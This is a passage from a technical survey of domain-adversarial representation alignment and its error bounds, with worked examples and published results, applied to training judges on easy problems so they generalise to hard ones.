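| Computer-generated numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
| Computer-generated signs → GTSRB | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

In the later paper, accuracy on MNIST-M is a few points lower, at 52.3% without adaptation and 76.7% with it, but the gain is about the same. Johansson and colleagues point out that the two sets of images don't overlap as inputs, since full-colour images have probability zero in MNIST. They take the results as support for the idea that a representation can have the same distribution on both sets and still determine the digit, at least approximately. So training can create useful overlap in the representation even when the inputs have none. In the earlier paper, the adapted network still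 got nearly a fifth of the target digits wrong, compared with about 1% when it was trained with target labels.

The same method failed when adapting from MNIST to SVHN. Accuracy was about 25% without adaptation, and the adversarial training did not improve it. Ganin and colleagues found that, before adaptation, the representations of the two sets were well separated in a network trained on MNIST but much more mixed in one trained on SVHN. They thought this was probably why the method worked in only one direction. SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it learns features that also suit plain digits. If hard problems are more varied than easy ones, having labels only for easy problems is like having labels only for MNIST.

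The gains were much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues trained models to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones for one kind of product (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances) and tested them on another. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs of training and test products was 76.3% for the adversarial network and 76.1% for the same network without the penalty.

A second comparison on the reviews raises doubts about whether the divergence is a good guide to accuracy. Ganin and colleagues also tried features from a method that learns, without labels, to restore randomly corrupted reviews. With these features, the ordinary network's average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, even though the different kinds of review became easier to tell apart. Adding the adversarial penalty reduced the divergence and raised the average to 81.3%, so most of the improvement came from better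 features rather than from matching the two sets. The theorem allows the error to fall while the divergence grows, because it only sets an upper limit on the error.

### Where the approach stands

In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) call domain invariance a classical approach. They note that representations can match across domains while their relationship to the label still differs, which may harm performance on the target domain. They instead try to recover the hidden variables that produced the data and separate them by how they relate to the label. For example, if the label is whether a picture contains a horse, the shape of the head, a saddle and the background are three different kinds of variable.

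To do this they need many labelled sets that differ from one another. One of their theorems, for recovering the variables that matter to the label, requires more than twice as many sets as hidden variables, so ten variables would take at least 21 sets. This requirement is hard to meet if the only labelled data are one collection of easy problems.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites six earlier studies which found that models trained simply to minimise the average loss on all the labelled data often rival more elaborate methods, provided that researchers choose the settings carefully. These methods include domain adaptation, but also others that don't use unlabelled target data, so the finding doesn't show how plain training compares with the adversarial network in particular.

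Their explanation is that real data often depend on an unrecorded factor whose distribution changes between the training and test sets. In their simulated example, an outcome rises with a measurement within every group but falls with it when the groups are pooled, because an unrecorded factor differs between groups. Simple regression on the pooled data learns the wrong direction, and they report similar behaviour from three methods designed to cope with changes in distribution. Information about which group a case belongs to helps, but a domain-invariant representation removes this information.

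This explanation does not apply directly to problems such as sums, where the question's text determines the answer and no relevant factor is unrecorded. But a representation can create an unrecorded factor by discarding part of the question. If z is the last digit of a number, the tens digit is unrecorded, and its distribution shifts from always 0 in the easy numbers to 1 through 9 in the hard ones.

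Another line of work uses more than two sets. In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) train a network on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, with a classifier that predicts which source each case came from. The aim is to do well on a new source from which the learner has no data, not even unlabelled inputs. With two sources, the classifier's best score is 1 plus a divergence of the same family as the one in the bound, and Deng and colleagues derive the score's limit as the number of sources grows. They also give conditions for good performance on a new source, which has to be close enough to the training sources. School grades could serve as the sources, but problems well beyond the highest labelled grade might be too far away for the guarantee to apply.

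In Ganin and colleagues' experiments, the two sets differ in appearance or subject matter, and people can label both, so the researchers could measure accuracy. If the sets differed in difficulty instead, the domain classifier would use whatever distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, such as the length of a question or the number of steps needed to solve it. The penalty would then push the feature extractor to discard that information, even if the answer depends on it.

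## Why forced alignment can raise the error on hard problems

Discarding whatever distinguishes hard problems from easy ones reduces the divergence in the bound on the hard error, but it can also raise λ, the lowest joint error. Johansson and colleagues proved that fixing a representation can't increase the divergence or decrease λ. Before training, the network could learn any combination of a map φ and a head. Once φ is fixed, only the predictors that take φ(x) as input remain, and they are a subset of the original class. The largest gap in disagreement, which determines the divergence, can't be larger over a subset, and the lowest joint error can't be lower.

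A large λ does more than weaken the guarantee. Since λ is the smallest possible value of err_S(h) + err_T(h), every head satisfies

err_T(h) ≥ λ − err_S(h).

A head that makes no errors on easy problems is therefore wrong on at least a fraction λ of the hard ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states that no amount of alignment can make the hard error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

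### A map that reverses the rule

In the interval example from Zhao and colleagues, λ rises from 0 to 1. Each input is a single number. Easy problems are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Hard problems are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 everywhere else labels every problem correctly, so λ = 0 for the class of interval classifiers.

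Now suppose the network learns the map

z = x + 1 for easy problems and z = x − 1 for hard ones.

This map is a single function of x, because every easy input is below zero and every hard input is above zero. It spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the distributions of z match exactly. But the easy label is 1 when z is above 1/2, and the hard label is 1 when z is below 1/2. At z = 0.7, for example, the easy problem is x = −0.3, with label 1, and the hard problem is x = 1.7, with label 0.

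Whatever a head predicts at some z, it is right about one of the two problems there and wrong about the other. If f_S(z) is the easy label and f_T(z) = 1 − f_S(z) the hard one, then

err_S(h) + err_T(h) = ∫ (|h(z) − f_S(z)| + |h(z) − f_T(z)|) dz = ∫ 1 dz = 1,

where the integrals run from 0 to 1. Every head has a joint error of exactly 1, so λ = 1. A head that fits the easy labels perfectly gets every hard problem wrong.

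Without the map, an interval classifier that fits the easy labels has to start at −1/2 and end somewhere above 0. If it ends before 1 or after 2, it gives every hard problem the same label and is wrong on half of them. If it ends between 1 and 2, its error is lower. So the hard error is at most 0.5 without the map, but always 1 with alignment.

Another map aligns the two sets equally well without raising the error on hard problems. It sends hard problems from x to z = 2 − x, which reverses their order, so the label is 1 above z = 1/2 in both sets. The table compares the two maps with the original inputs, using interval classifiers throughout.

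| | Original inputs | Hard set shifted (x − 1) | Hard set reversed (2 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy error of the fitted classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bound on the hard error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual hard error | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A learner without hard labels can compute only the first two rows, which are the same for both maps. A learner that favours smooth functions has some reason to choose the reversing map, because it can stay level across the gap between 0 and 1, while the shifting map has to drop from 1 to 0 there. That choice happens to be right in this example, but if the hard labels were swapped, it would get every hard problem wrong.

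### Two coordinates that look equally good

Forced alignment can also raise the hard error with a simpler map than the shifting map, which may seem contrived. In the two-coordinate example from Johansson and colleagues, the network keeps either the horizontal coordinate x₁ or the vertical coordinate x₂. Either choice gives zero easy error and a perfect match between the two sets, but the label depends on x₂, and a head that reads x₁ gets every hard point wrong.

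With z = x₁, the rule is reversed at every z, as in the interval example, so λ is 1 for x₁ but 0 for x₂. (The printed version of the example predicts 1 when z > 0 for both coordinates and attributes the failure to x₂. For x₁ the rule has to be z < 0, and x₁ is the coordinate that fails.)

A network trained without the penalty might well use both coordinates. For instance, it could predict 1 for points above the diagonal, where x₂ > x₁. This rule fits every easy point, because they all lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, but it is wrong on half the hard points. The distributions of x₂ − x₁ on the easy and hard points have a total variation distance of 2/3, so the penalty would push the network away from using this difference and towards using a single coordinate. The hard error would then move from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, depending on which coordinate the network kept.

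The example also shows that alignment can fail even when a suitable representation exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends domain-adversarial training when some representation keeps the information about the label and discards only irrelevant differences between the sets. Here x₂ is such a representation, but the learner may find x₁ instead. Johansson and colleagues point out that the existence of a suitable representation is necessary but not sufficient for alignment, or any other method, to succeed reliably. In the divisibility example, the wrong feature even gets the smaller penalty, since the distance is 0 for the last digit and 1/15 for the remainder.

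### Cases that the data leave undetermined

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved a lower bound that covers both examples. Let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the probability of label 1 at z among easy and hard problems, and let m be the average of |f_S(z) − f_T(z)| over hard problems. If the labels are certain at each z, m is the fraction of hard problems on which the two rules disagree. Let D be the integral of |p_S(z) − p_T(z)|, which is twice the total variation distance. Then

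err_T(h) ≥ m − err_S(h) − D.

Wherever the two rules disagree, h can agree with at most one of them. So on hard problems, err_T(h) plus the rate at which h disagrees with the easy rule is at least m. That disagreement rate is at most err_S(h) + D, where err_S(h) is the rate at which h disagrees with the easy rule on easy problems.

The same terms also give an upper bound, err_T(h) ≤ m + err_S(h) + D. Training can bring err_S(h) and D to zero by fitting the easy labels and aligning the two sets perfectly. The hard error is then exactly m, which nobody can compute without hard labels. In the interval example with the shifting map, m = 1.

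Mehra and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation. Each set has two round clouds of points in a plane, one for each label. The learner chooses a direction and keeps only each point's position along it, trying to reduce both the error on easy problems and the mismatch between the sets. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the head's output and the true probability of label 1 at each position.

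In the favourable case, the easy clouds are on the left, one above the other, and the hard clouds are on the right in the same arrangement. The learner keeps the vertical position, and the hard error is below 0.001. In the unfavourable case, the points are the same, but the labels of the two hard clouds are swapped. The learner receives the same data, so it keeps the vertical position again, and the hard error is above 0.99.

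A third arrangement has the easy clouds above and below the centre and the hard clouds to its left and right. The vertical direction fits the easy labels best, but the mismatch is smallest along either diagonal. The best compromise is close to a diagonal, and the two diagonals score equally well. From random starting directions, the search ended near each diagonal about equally often. The hard error was below 0.001 near one diagonal and about 0.33 near the other.

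If two solutions score equally well, a small amount of extra data can determine which one a network learns. Mehra and colleagues tested this by adding mislabelled target images to the labelled source set. They used MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. The table shows the accuracy of a domain-adversarial network on the target set.

| Wrongly labelled target images added | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST |
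|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| 2% | 63.5% | 94.7% |
| 4% | 28.4% | 34.3% |
| 6% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| 8% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 5.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 1% means the network has learned a consistent but wrong match between the digits of the two sets. Plots of the representations show that it lined up target digits with the wrong source digits. Mislabelling even 10% of the source images lowered accuracy much less.

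Alignment causes only part of this damage, because plain training also suffers when the labelled set contains wrong answers to target problems. In a simpler test, Mehra and colleagues used two crescent-shaped groups of points and moved them sideways to make the target set. With a small move and 10% wrongly labelled target points, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 53.2% under plain training and from 98.5% to 85.5% with the adversarial network. The wrong labels in these attacks are also chosen to mislead. Occasional mistakes by labellers would be less consistent, but a systematic mistake on the few hard problems in a mostly easy training set might have a similar effect.

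### When the label shares differ

In the interval and two-coordinate examples, half of the labels are 1 among both the easy and the hard problems, and some aligned representation allows every problem to be classified correctly. If one label is more common among hard problems than among easy ones, no aligned representation allows this.

Suppose one model proposes solutions to problems and another, the judge, decides whether each solution is correct. The proposed solutions are correct 90% of the time on easy problems but only 30% of the time on hard ones. People can check the solutions to easy problems, so the judge trains on those, with a penalty that aligns its representations of solutions to easy and hard problems.

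If the alignment is perfect, the judge must accept the same fraction q of solutions in both sets, because its verdict depends only on z and z has the same distribution in each. Since 90% of the easy solutions and 30% of the hard ones are correct, the judge's error is at least |0.9 − q| on the easy set and at least |q − 0.3| on the hard set. These errors add up to at least 0.6 for any q. A judge that makes no mistakes on the easy set accepts 90% of the solutions in both sets. At most 30 of every 90 hard solutions it accepts can be correct, so at least two thirds of them are wrong.

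Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general version of this argument. They were studying representations that hide a person's group, such as their sex, from the part of a model that makes decisions. With easy and hard problems in place of the two groups, their result is

err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ TV(labels) − TV(z),

where the first distance is between the label distributions of the two sets and the second between their distributions of z. For two possible answers, the distance between the labels is just the difference in shares, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

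The formula also covers partial alignment. A judge can be right about everything only if TV(z) is at least 0.6, which means that a classifier could tell easy from hard solutions with at least 80% accuracy. One such classifier guesses "easy" when the judge accepts a solution and "hard" when the judge rejects it. A penalty strong enough to bring the best classifier down to 65% accuracy reduces TV(z) to 0.3, so the judge's joint error is at least 0.3.

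Zhao and Gordon checked the tradeoff on data from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the data do. Without a penalty, the joint error over the two groups was 0.275, and the rate at which the network predicted a high income was 18.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. The strongest penalty cut this gap to 2.8 points but raised the joint error to 0.360. The network had labels for both groups, so missing labels did not cause the rise. If only easy problems have labels, the head is fitted to reduce errors on those problems alone, so most of the extra errors are likely to fall on the hard problems.

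### The Jensen–Shannon bound

The best-known result of this kind, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a different distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if their supports are disjoint. If someone draws one item from an equal mixture of P and Q, the divergence is the average number of bits the item gives about which of the two it came from. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance d, satisfies the triangle inequality.

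The proof uses the fact that the head's answer depends on x only through z. Probability theorists call such a sequence a Markov chain:

x → z → predicted answer.

The data-processing inequality applies to each step of a Markov chain, so the predicted answers contain no more information than z does about which set a problem came from. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of predictions for easy and hard problems is therefore at most d(z), the distance between the distributions of z for the same two sets.

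The proof then goes from the true labels of the easy set to those of the hard set by way of the predictions:

1. The distance from the true easy labels to the predicted easy labels is at most √err_S(h). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, a result known as Lin's lemma. With two possible answers, that distance is the difference between the true and predicted shares of label 1, which can't exceed the error rate.
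2. The distance from the easy predictions to the hard predictions is at most d(z).
3. The distance from the hard predictions to the true hard labels is at most √err_T(h), for the same reason as in step 1.

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between the two sets of true labels is no longer than this route:

d(labels) ≤ √err_S(h) + d(z) + √err_T(h).

For any two error rates, √err_S + √err_T is at most √(2(err_S + err_T)). If d(labels) is at least as large as d(z), rearranging and squaring gives

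err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(z))².

The bound applies to any algorithm and doesn't shrink with more data. Zhao and colleagues also showed that it holds even with separate maps for the two sets, since the proof needs only a shared head. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the bound in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* to any number of possible answers, and to a variant of the adversarial network whose domain classifier receives the head's predictions as well as z. They concluded that methods which learn invariant representations while minimising the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ, and proposed reweighting the easy examples to fix this.

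### Why the two bounds differ

For the judge, the easy labels have the distribution (0.9, 0.1), the hard ones (0.3, 0.7), and the average is (0.6, 0.4). The first sum in the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.326,

and the second is

0.3 log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.265.

Their average is 0.296, so d(labels) = √0.296 ≈ 0.544. With full alignment, d(z) = 0 and the bound is half of 0.296, or about 0.15. But by the total variation argument, the joint error is at least 0.6, four times as much.

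Both bounds are correct, but the weaker one loses a factor of about two at each of two steps. One of these losses comes from Lin's lemma, which bounds the divergence above by the total variation distance. The two are equal only in special cases, such as disjoint supports. Here the divergence between the labels is 0.296 and the total variation distance is 0.6. If the judge makes no errors on the easy set, the triangle inequality gives √err_T ≥ 0.544, so err_T ≥ 0.296, which is about half of 0.6.

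The other half is lost in the last step, which replaces the sum of two square roots with the square root of a sum. That step is exact only if the two errors are equal. With an error of 0.074 on each set, the square roots add up to 0.544 and the joint error is 0.148, so the final bound has to allow for this case. But under full alignment, no judge can have errors this low on both sets. Its acceptance rate would have to be at least 0.826 on the easy set and at most 0.374 on the hard one, while full alignment makes the two rates equal.

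When the representations match exactly, the total variation bound is always at least as strong as the Jensen–Shannon bound, and the minimum of 0.6 can be reached. Suppose z takes two values, "accept" and "reject", and 90% of the solutions in each set have the value "accept". In the easy set, these are exactly the correct solutions. In the hard set, they include all the correct solutions, which make up 30% of the set, and incorrect solutions that make up another 60%. The judge then makes no errors on the easy set and has an error of 0.6 on the hard set. If the representations match only partially, the Jensen–Shannon bound can occasionally be stronger, because the two distances measure differences in z differently.

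Both bounds are zero when the label shares agree, however bad the representation is. Zhao and colleagues note that in their interval example, the bound on the joint error is 0 although the joint error is 1. The bound from Mehra and colleagues gives the right value there, but computing it requires knowing how the label rules differ at each z. The bounds based on label shares require only the overall share of each answer among hard problems, which someone might be able to estimate without labelling individual problems.

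Both also concern the joint error, so to get a figure for the hard set one has to subtract the easy error, which is usually small after training. Neither shows that a network without the penalty would do better. A judge trained only on easy solutions might accept nearly everything. With 70% of the hard solutions incorrect, its hard error would be about 0.7, compared with a minimum of 0.6 for the aligned judge. But the judge trained without the penalty could in principle be right about all the hard solutions, while the aligned judge could do so only by making many errors on the easy set.

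### What happens in practice

Zhao and colleagues tested their prediction with the original domain-adversarial network on the digit-image sets MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The proportions of the ten digits differ between the sets. The researchers converted all the images to 16 × 16 greyscale, trained the network on four pairs of sets, and tracked its accuracy on the target set during training.

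In all four cases, target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the labelled source images kept rising. Anyone using only source accuracy to decide when to stop would therefore have trained well past the point of best target accuracy.

They then made the label shares more unequal. In one experiment they removed 70% of the images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The same decline appeared, and it was larger on average over five runs.

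If all ten digits were equally common at first, removing 70% of the images of five digits would reduce those five from 50% of the set to 23%. By the total variation argument, full alignment would then force a joint error of at least 0.27. The digit shares differ less in the original sets, so the minimum there is much lower. The decline is larger when the imbalance is larger, which suggests that label shares are part of the cause. But the sets also differ in appearance, which could also lead a network to match the wrong digits.

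*RLSbench* (2023) compared 13 popular adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions, covering images, tables and text, with varying label shares. It found that failures under changes in label shares were more widespread than earlier work had found. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that adversarial alignment can also impair transfer when it distorts useful structure in the features while suppressing differences between the sets.

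Alignment doesn't always do harm. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applied it to a language model with easy and hard tasks. The paper trained a reward model, which scores the quality of a text, starting from the language model Gemma-2b. The labelled set contained short fragments of arguments with human ratings, and the target set contained long student essays without ratings. A penalty reduced the Wasserstein distance between the model's representations of the two sets. The paper then measured the rank correlation between the model's scores for the essays and human ratings.

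| Training | Rank correlation on essays |
|---|---|
| Ratings of fragments only | 0.508 |
| Fragments, plus practice at predicting the text of preferred fragments | 0.562 |
| Fragments, plus practice at predicting the text of essays | 0.558 |
| Fragments, plus the alignment penalty | 0.556 |
| Ratings of essays | 0.855 |

Adding the penalty worked better than training on the fragments alone, but it closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on essay ratings. Two methods that don't force the representations to match did equally well, given the variation of 0.01 to 0.025 between runs. The penalty helped more in the paper's other tests, such as transferring preferences from English to Korean, where the text changes but the difficulty of the task does not.

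Rank correlation may also not show some of the harm that alignment does. If essays are on average worse than fragments, a penalty that matches the two sets may raise all the essays' scores together. The correlation would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But if the same shift happens in a judge that has to accept or reject each solution, the judge will accept more wrong solutions.

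Wu and Choudhury also bound the target error by the source error plus a multiple of a Wasserstein distance, with no λ term. However, this distance is between the two distributions of prompts and responses, which are fixed before training. The penalty instead reduces the distance between representations, and a bound using that distance would need another term for any difference between the label rules at the same z.

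## Covering hard problems without matching their distribution

The aligned judge fails because it has to accept the same share of easy and hard solutions, which transfer doesn't require. Suppose instead that the judge's representation z takes one value for every correct solution and another for every incorrect one. Since 90% of easy solutions and 30% of hard ones are correct, the distributions of z are 0.6 apart in total variation. But both values occur among the labelled easy solutions and correspond to the same label in both sets, so a judge that learns from easy solutions classifies every hard one correctly. Every value of z in the hard set has to occur in the easy set, but it can be much more common in one set than in the other.

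### Distances that rank the wrong case as closer

Johansson and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, the easy distribution completely covers the hard one. In the second, much of the hard distribution lies where there are no easy problems. Yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that many adaptation methods try to reduce, is larger in the first case.

The same reversal occurs with simple distributions. Let z be a single number, and let every distribution be uniform over an interval. In case A, easy problems lie between 0 and 4 and hard ones between 0 and 1. In case B, easy problems lie between 0 and 3 and hard ones between 1 and 4.

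| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.5 | 1 |
| Best accuracy at telling easy from hard | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Hard problems outside the easy support | none | 33% |

A penalty based on any of the first three rows would be larger in case A, where coverage is already complete.

Johansson and colleagues propose a measure that ignores such harmless differences, the support sufficiency divergence. Choose a small threshold ε, and call z thinly covered if the easy density p_S(z) is below ε and the hard density p_T(z) is at least as large as p_S(z). The divergence, in the form that their proofs use, is

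d_ε = ∫ (p_T(z) − p_S(z)) dz,

where the integral runs over the thinly covered z only. It lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.2 it is 0 in case A, because the easy density is 0.25 wherever hard problems occur, and 0.33 in case B. (The paper's own pair of problems has the same two values.) It is also one-way. If the easy and hard sets in case A swap places, it rises from 0 to 0.75.

One weakness of the measure is that densities depend on the scale of z. Multiplying every z in case A by ten divides the densities by ten, so the easy density falls to 0.025 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.75, although the problems haven't changed. Anyone using the measure has to fix the scale of the representation before choosing ε.

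### The bound, term by term

The divergence appears in a bound on the hard error:

err_T ≤ E_S[w(z) · loss] + M d_ε + η.

The first term is the average loss on easy problems after reweighting. The weight w(z) is p_T(z)/p_S(z) where the easy density is at least ε, and 1 elsewhere. In the second term, M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for error rates. Suppose z falls into three regions.

| Region | Share of easy problems | Share of hard problems | Error on easy problems there |
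|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | none to measure |

The head's overall error on easy problems is 2.6%. Multiplying region 1's weight by a third and region 2's by one and a half raises this to 3.2%. Region 3 adds 20 percentage points because the bound assumes that the head gets every problem there wrong. The total is 23.2% plus η.

The last term, η, is the average, over hard problems, of the difference between the head's error rate on hard problems at each z and the error rate it would have if the easy label rule held there. If the head is wrong on 30% of the hard problems in region 2, rather than the 5% seen among easy ones, η is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Region 3 has no easy label rule to compare with, but the second term already uses the worst-case error there. Computing the first two terms requires only easy labels and unlabelled hard problems,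 while computing η requires hard labels.

When the easy and hard distributions are identical, this bound reduces to the easy error, whereas the older bound still adds λ. A smaller ε reduces the worst-case term but allows larger weights, so a few easy examples can dominate the estimate.

If φ is one-to-one, z identifies the input, so both sets have the same label rule at every z and η is 0. But such a map can't create overlap that the inputs lack. To add coverage, φ has to merge inputs, which can make η positive. In the divisibility example, a model that keeps the full number has η = 0 but a coverage term of 1. A model that keeps only the last digit has a coverage term of 0, and η accounts for all of its 46.7% error. Keeping the remainder of the digit sum makes both terms 0, but the available data don't identify this representation.

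### Removing digits from the target

Johansson and colleagues tested what happens when a network is trained to match two distributions even though coverage would be enough. The labelled set was MNIST, with all ten handwritten digits. The target was also MNIST, but with more and more digits removed, so the labelled set always covered it. They trained the domain-adversarial network with penalties of different strengths, including zero, which is ordinary training. They then repeated the experiment with the target replaced by MNIST-M, which blends the digits with colour photographs.

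On plain MNIST, the adversarial network got steadily worse as more digits were removed. On MNIST-M, the penalty helped while few digits were missing, but as more were removed, the network eventually did no better than one trained on the labelled images alone.

Exact matching should cause errors here because the label shares differ. If all digits are equally common in the labelled images and three are missing from the target, a head that classifies the labelled images correctly would misclassify at least 30% of the target images after exact matching.

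The team also froze each learned representation and fitted a new head to it using target labels. This head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the representation had kept the information that distinguishes the target digits. The problem was mostly that the relation between z and the digit differed between the labelled set and the target. For instance, some images of a 7 may lie where the labelled zeros lie. A head fitted to target labels can learn that this region corresponds to 7, but a head fitted to the labelled set will predict 0. So η can be large even when z determines the right answer to every hard problem.

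This result doesn't show that λ was small, because a small λ requires one head that works on both sets, and the new head had to work only on the target. Refitting the head also doesn't help when nobody can label the hard problems.

### Limiting the ratio instead of matching

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, replace the demand for equal densities with a one-sided limit:

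p_T(z) ≤ (1 + β) p_S(z) for every z.

With β = 0 this is exact matching. With a larger β, easy problems can be much more common than hard ones at some z without penalty. For the judge with two values of z, incorrect solutions make up 70% of the hard set and 10% of the easy set, so 1 + β has to be at least 7. A larger β also weakens the guarantee. With 1 + β = 7, an easy error of 1% allows a hard error of up to 7%, even if the label rule carries over perfectly. Choosing β also requires some idea of the label shares among hard problems.

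One of Wu and colleagues' methods needs only a small change to the adversarial network. In each batch, it ranks the easy examples by how strongly the domain classifier scores them as hard, and uses only the top 1/(1 + β) of them in the domain loss, which is the top fifth when β = 4. The others can lie anywhere in the representation space. Wu and colleagues have no proof that this works with small batches, but they found that it worked well in practice.

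They tested it on MNIST and USPS, with a target that contained either half of the digits or all of them. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target.

| Labelled set → target | Target digits | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| MNIST → USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
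| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS → MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

With half the digits missing, the relaxed version beat both alternatives every time, but its performance depends on β. In the second row, β = 2 gave only 48.7%, well below the result without adaptation, and there is no direct way to detect this without target labels.

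Relaxing the ratio also doesn't stop a network from covering hard problems with easy ones with the opposite label. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the hard inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label and each containing some inputs from the easy support. Their example is telling cats from dogs when the labelled animals are small to medium and the target animals are medium to large. If φ is continuous and leaves a gap between labelled cats and labelled dogs, it can't split the target cats across that gap, so it puts the large cats on the same side as the medium ones. A head that makes no errors on the easy inputs then makes none on the hard inputs.

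A more general version tolerates exceptions:

err_T ≤ (1 + β) err_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of hard problems that break the ratio limit, δ₂ is the share of easy problems outside the cleanly separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of hard problems with no chain of small steps to an easy one. With β = 1, 1% error on easy problems, δ₁ = 2%, δ₂ = 1% and δ₃ = 5%, the bound is 17%.

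The assumption suits animals that vary in size, but it seems a poor fit for written solutions that vary in difficulty. If we measure the distance between two texts by the number of characters that differ, a correct easy solution and an incorrect one may be only one character apart, and φ has to put them on opposite sides of the gap. The proof allows only steps too small for φ to cross the gap, so changing even one character is too large a step, and no chain of texts can link a hard solution to an easy one. A different measure of distance, perhaps one based on meaning, might avoid this. Wu and colleagues also say that their assumption may not cover cases where the sets of easy and hard problems are disjoint, as two-digit and ten-digit sums are.

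### Matching within each label

Another repair lets the label shares differ but asks that problems with the same label look alike in z. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift:

p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every label y.

For the judge, correct hard solutions must have the same distribution as correct easy ones, and incorrect hard solutions the same distribution as incorrect easy ones. If this holds, any head's joint error is at most twice the larger of its error rates on correct and incorrect easy solutions.

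Nobody can match the sets label by label without hard labels, so the method first estimates the hard label shares from the head's own answers. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of the correct easy solutions and 5% of the incorrect ones. If generalized label shift holds, it accepts hard solutions at the same two rates. If a share s of them is correct, it therefore accepts

0.98s + 0.05(1 − s)

of them overall. An acceptance rate of 32.9% then implies s = 0.3. In the domain loss, training counts each correct easy solution 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 times and each incorrect one 0.7/0.1 = 7 times, and matches the hard distribution to this reweighted easy one. It updates the estimates as the head improves.

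This assumption could easily fail on hard problems, because their wrong answers may be more convincing than wrong answers to easy ones. If the judge accepts 40% of the incorrect hard solutions, its overall acceptance rate is 57.4%, and the method estimates that 56% of the hard solutions are correct when only 30% are. The weights are then wrong too, and the alignment treats many convincing mistakes as correct solutions.

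Even a perfect match to the reweighted distribution implies generalized label shift only if each label occupies its own region of z and that region is the same in the easy and hard sets. In the interval example where the map reverses the rule, half the labels are 1 in each set, so the estimated weights are correct and the match is perfect, but every hard answer is wrong. Every hard label must also occur among the easy labels, which is true for "correct" and "incorrect" but not for the totals of ten-digit sums.

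The method helps when the domains differ mainly in their label shares. On 100 tasks made from MNIST and USPS with unequal label shares, it beat the original adversarial network every time, by 6.55% on average, and by 8.14% when given the true weights. In digit tasks with a strong imbalance, reweighting only the domain loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%. These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, so choosing when to stop would have required target labels.

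Later comparisons are less favourable. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, match only the supports of the two sets and ignore how common each z is. *CASUAL* (2023) matches supports within each label, using the head's predictions in place of the missing target labels. It includes this comparison of percentage accuracy on one benchmark:

| Method | No change in label shares | Largest change tested |
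|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | 96.2 | 72.3 |
| Reweighted domain-adversarial | 97.5 | 73.3 |
| Relaxed alignment | 87.4 | 85.2 |
| Supports matched | 94.1 | 84.7 |
| Supports matched within each label | 98.0 | 88.3 |

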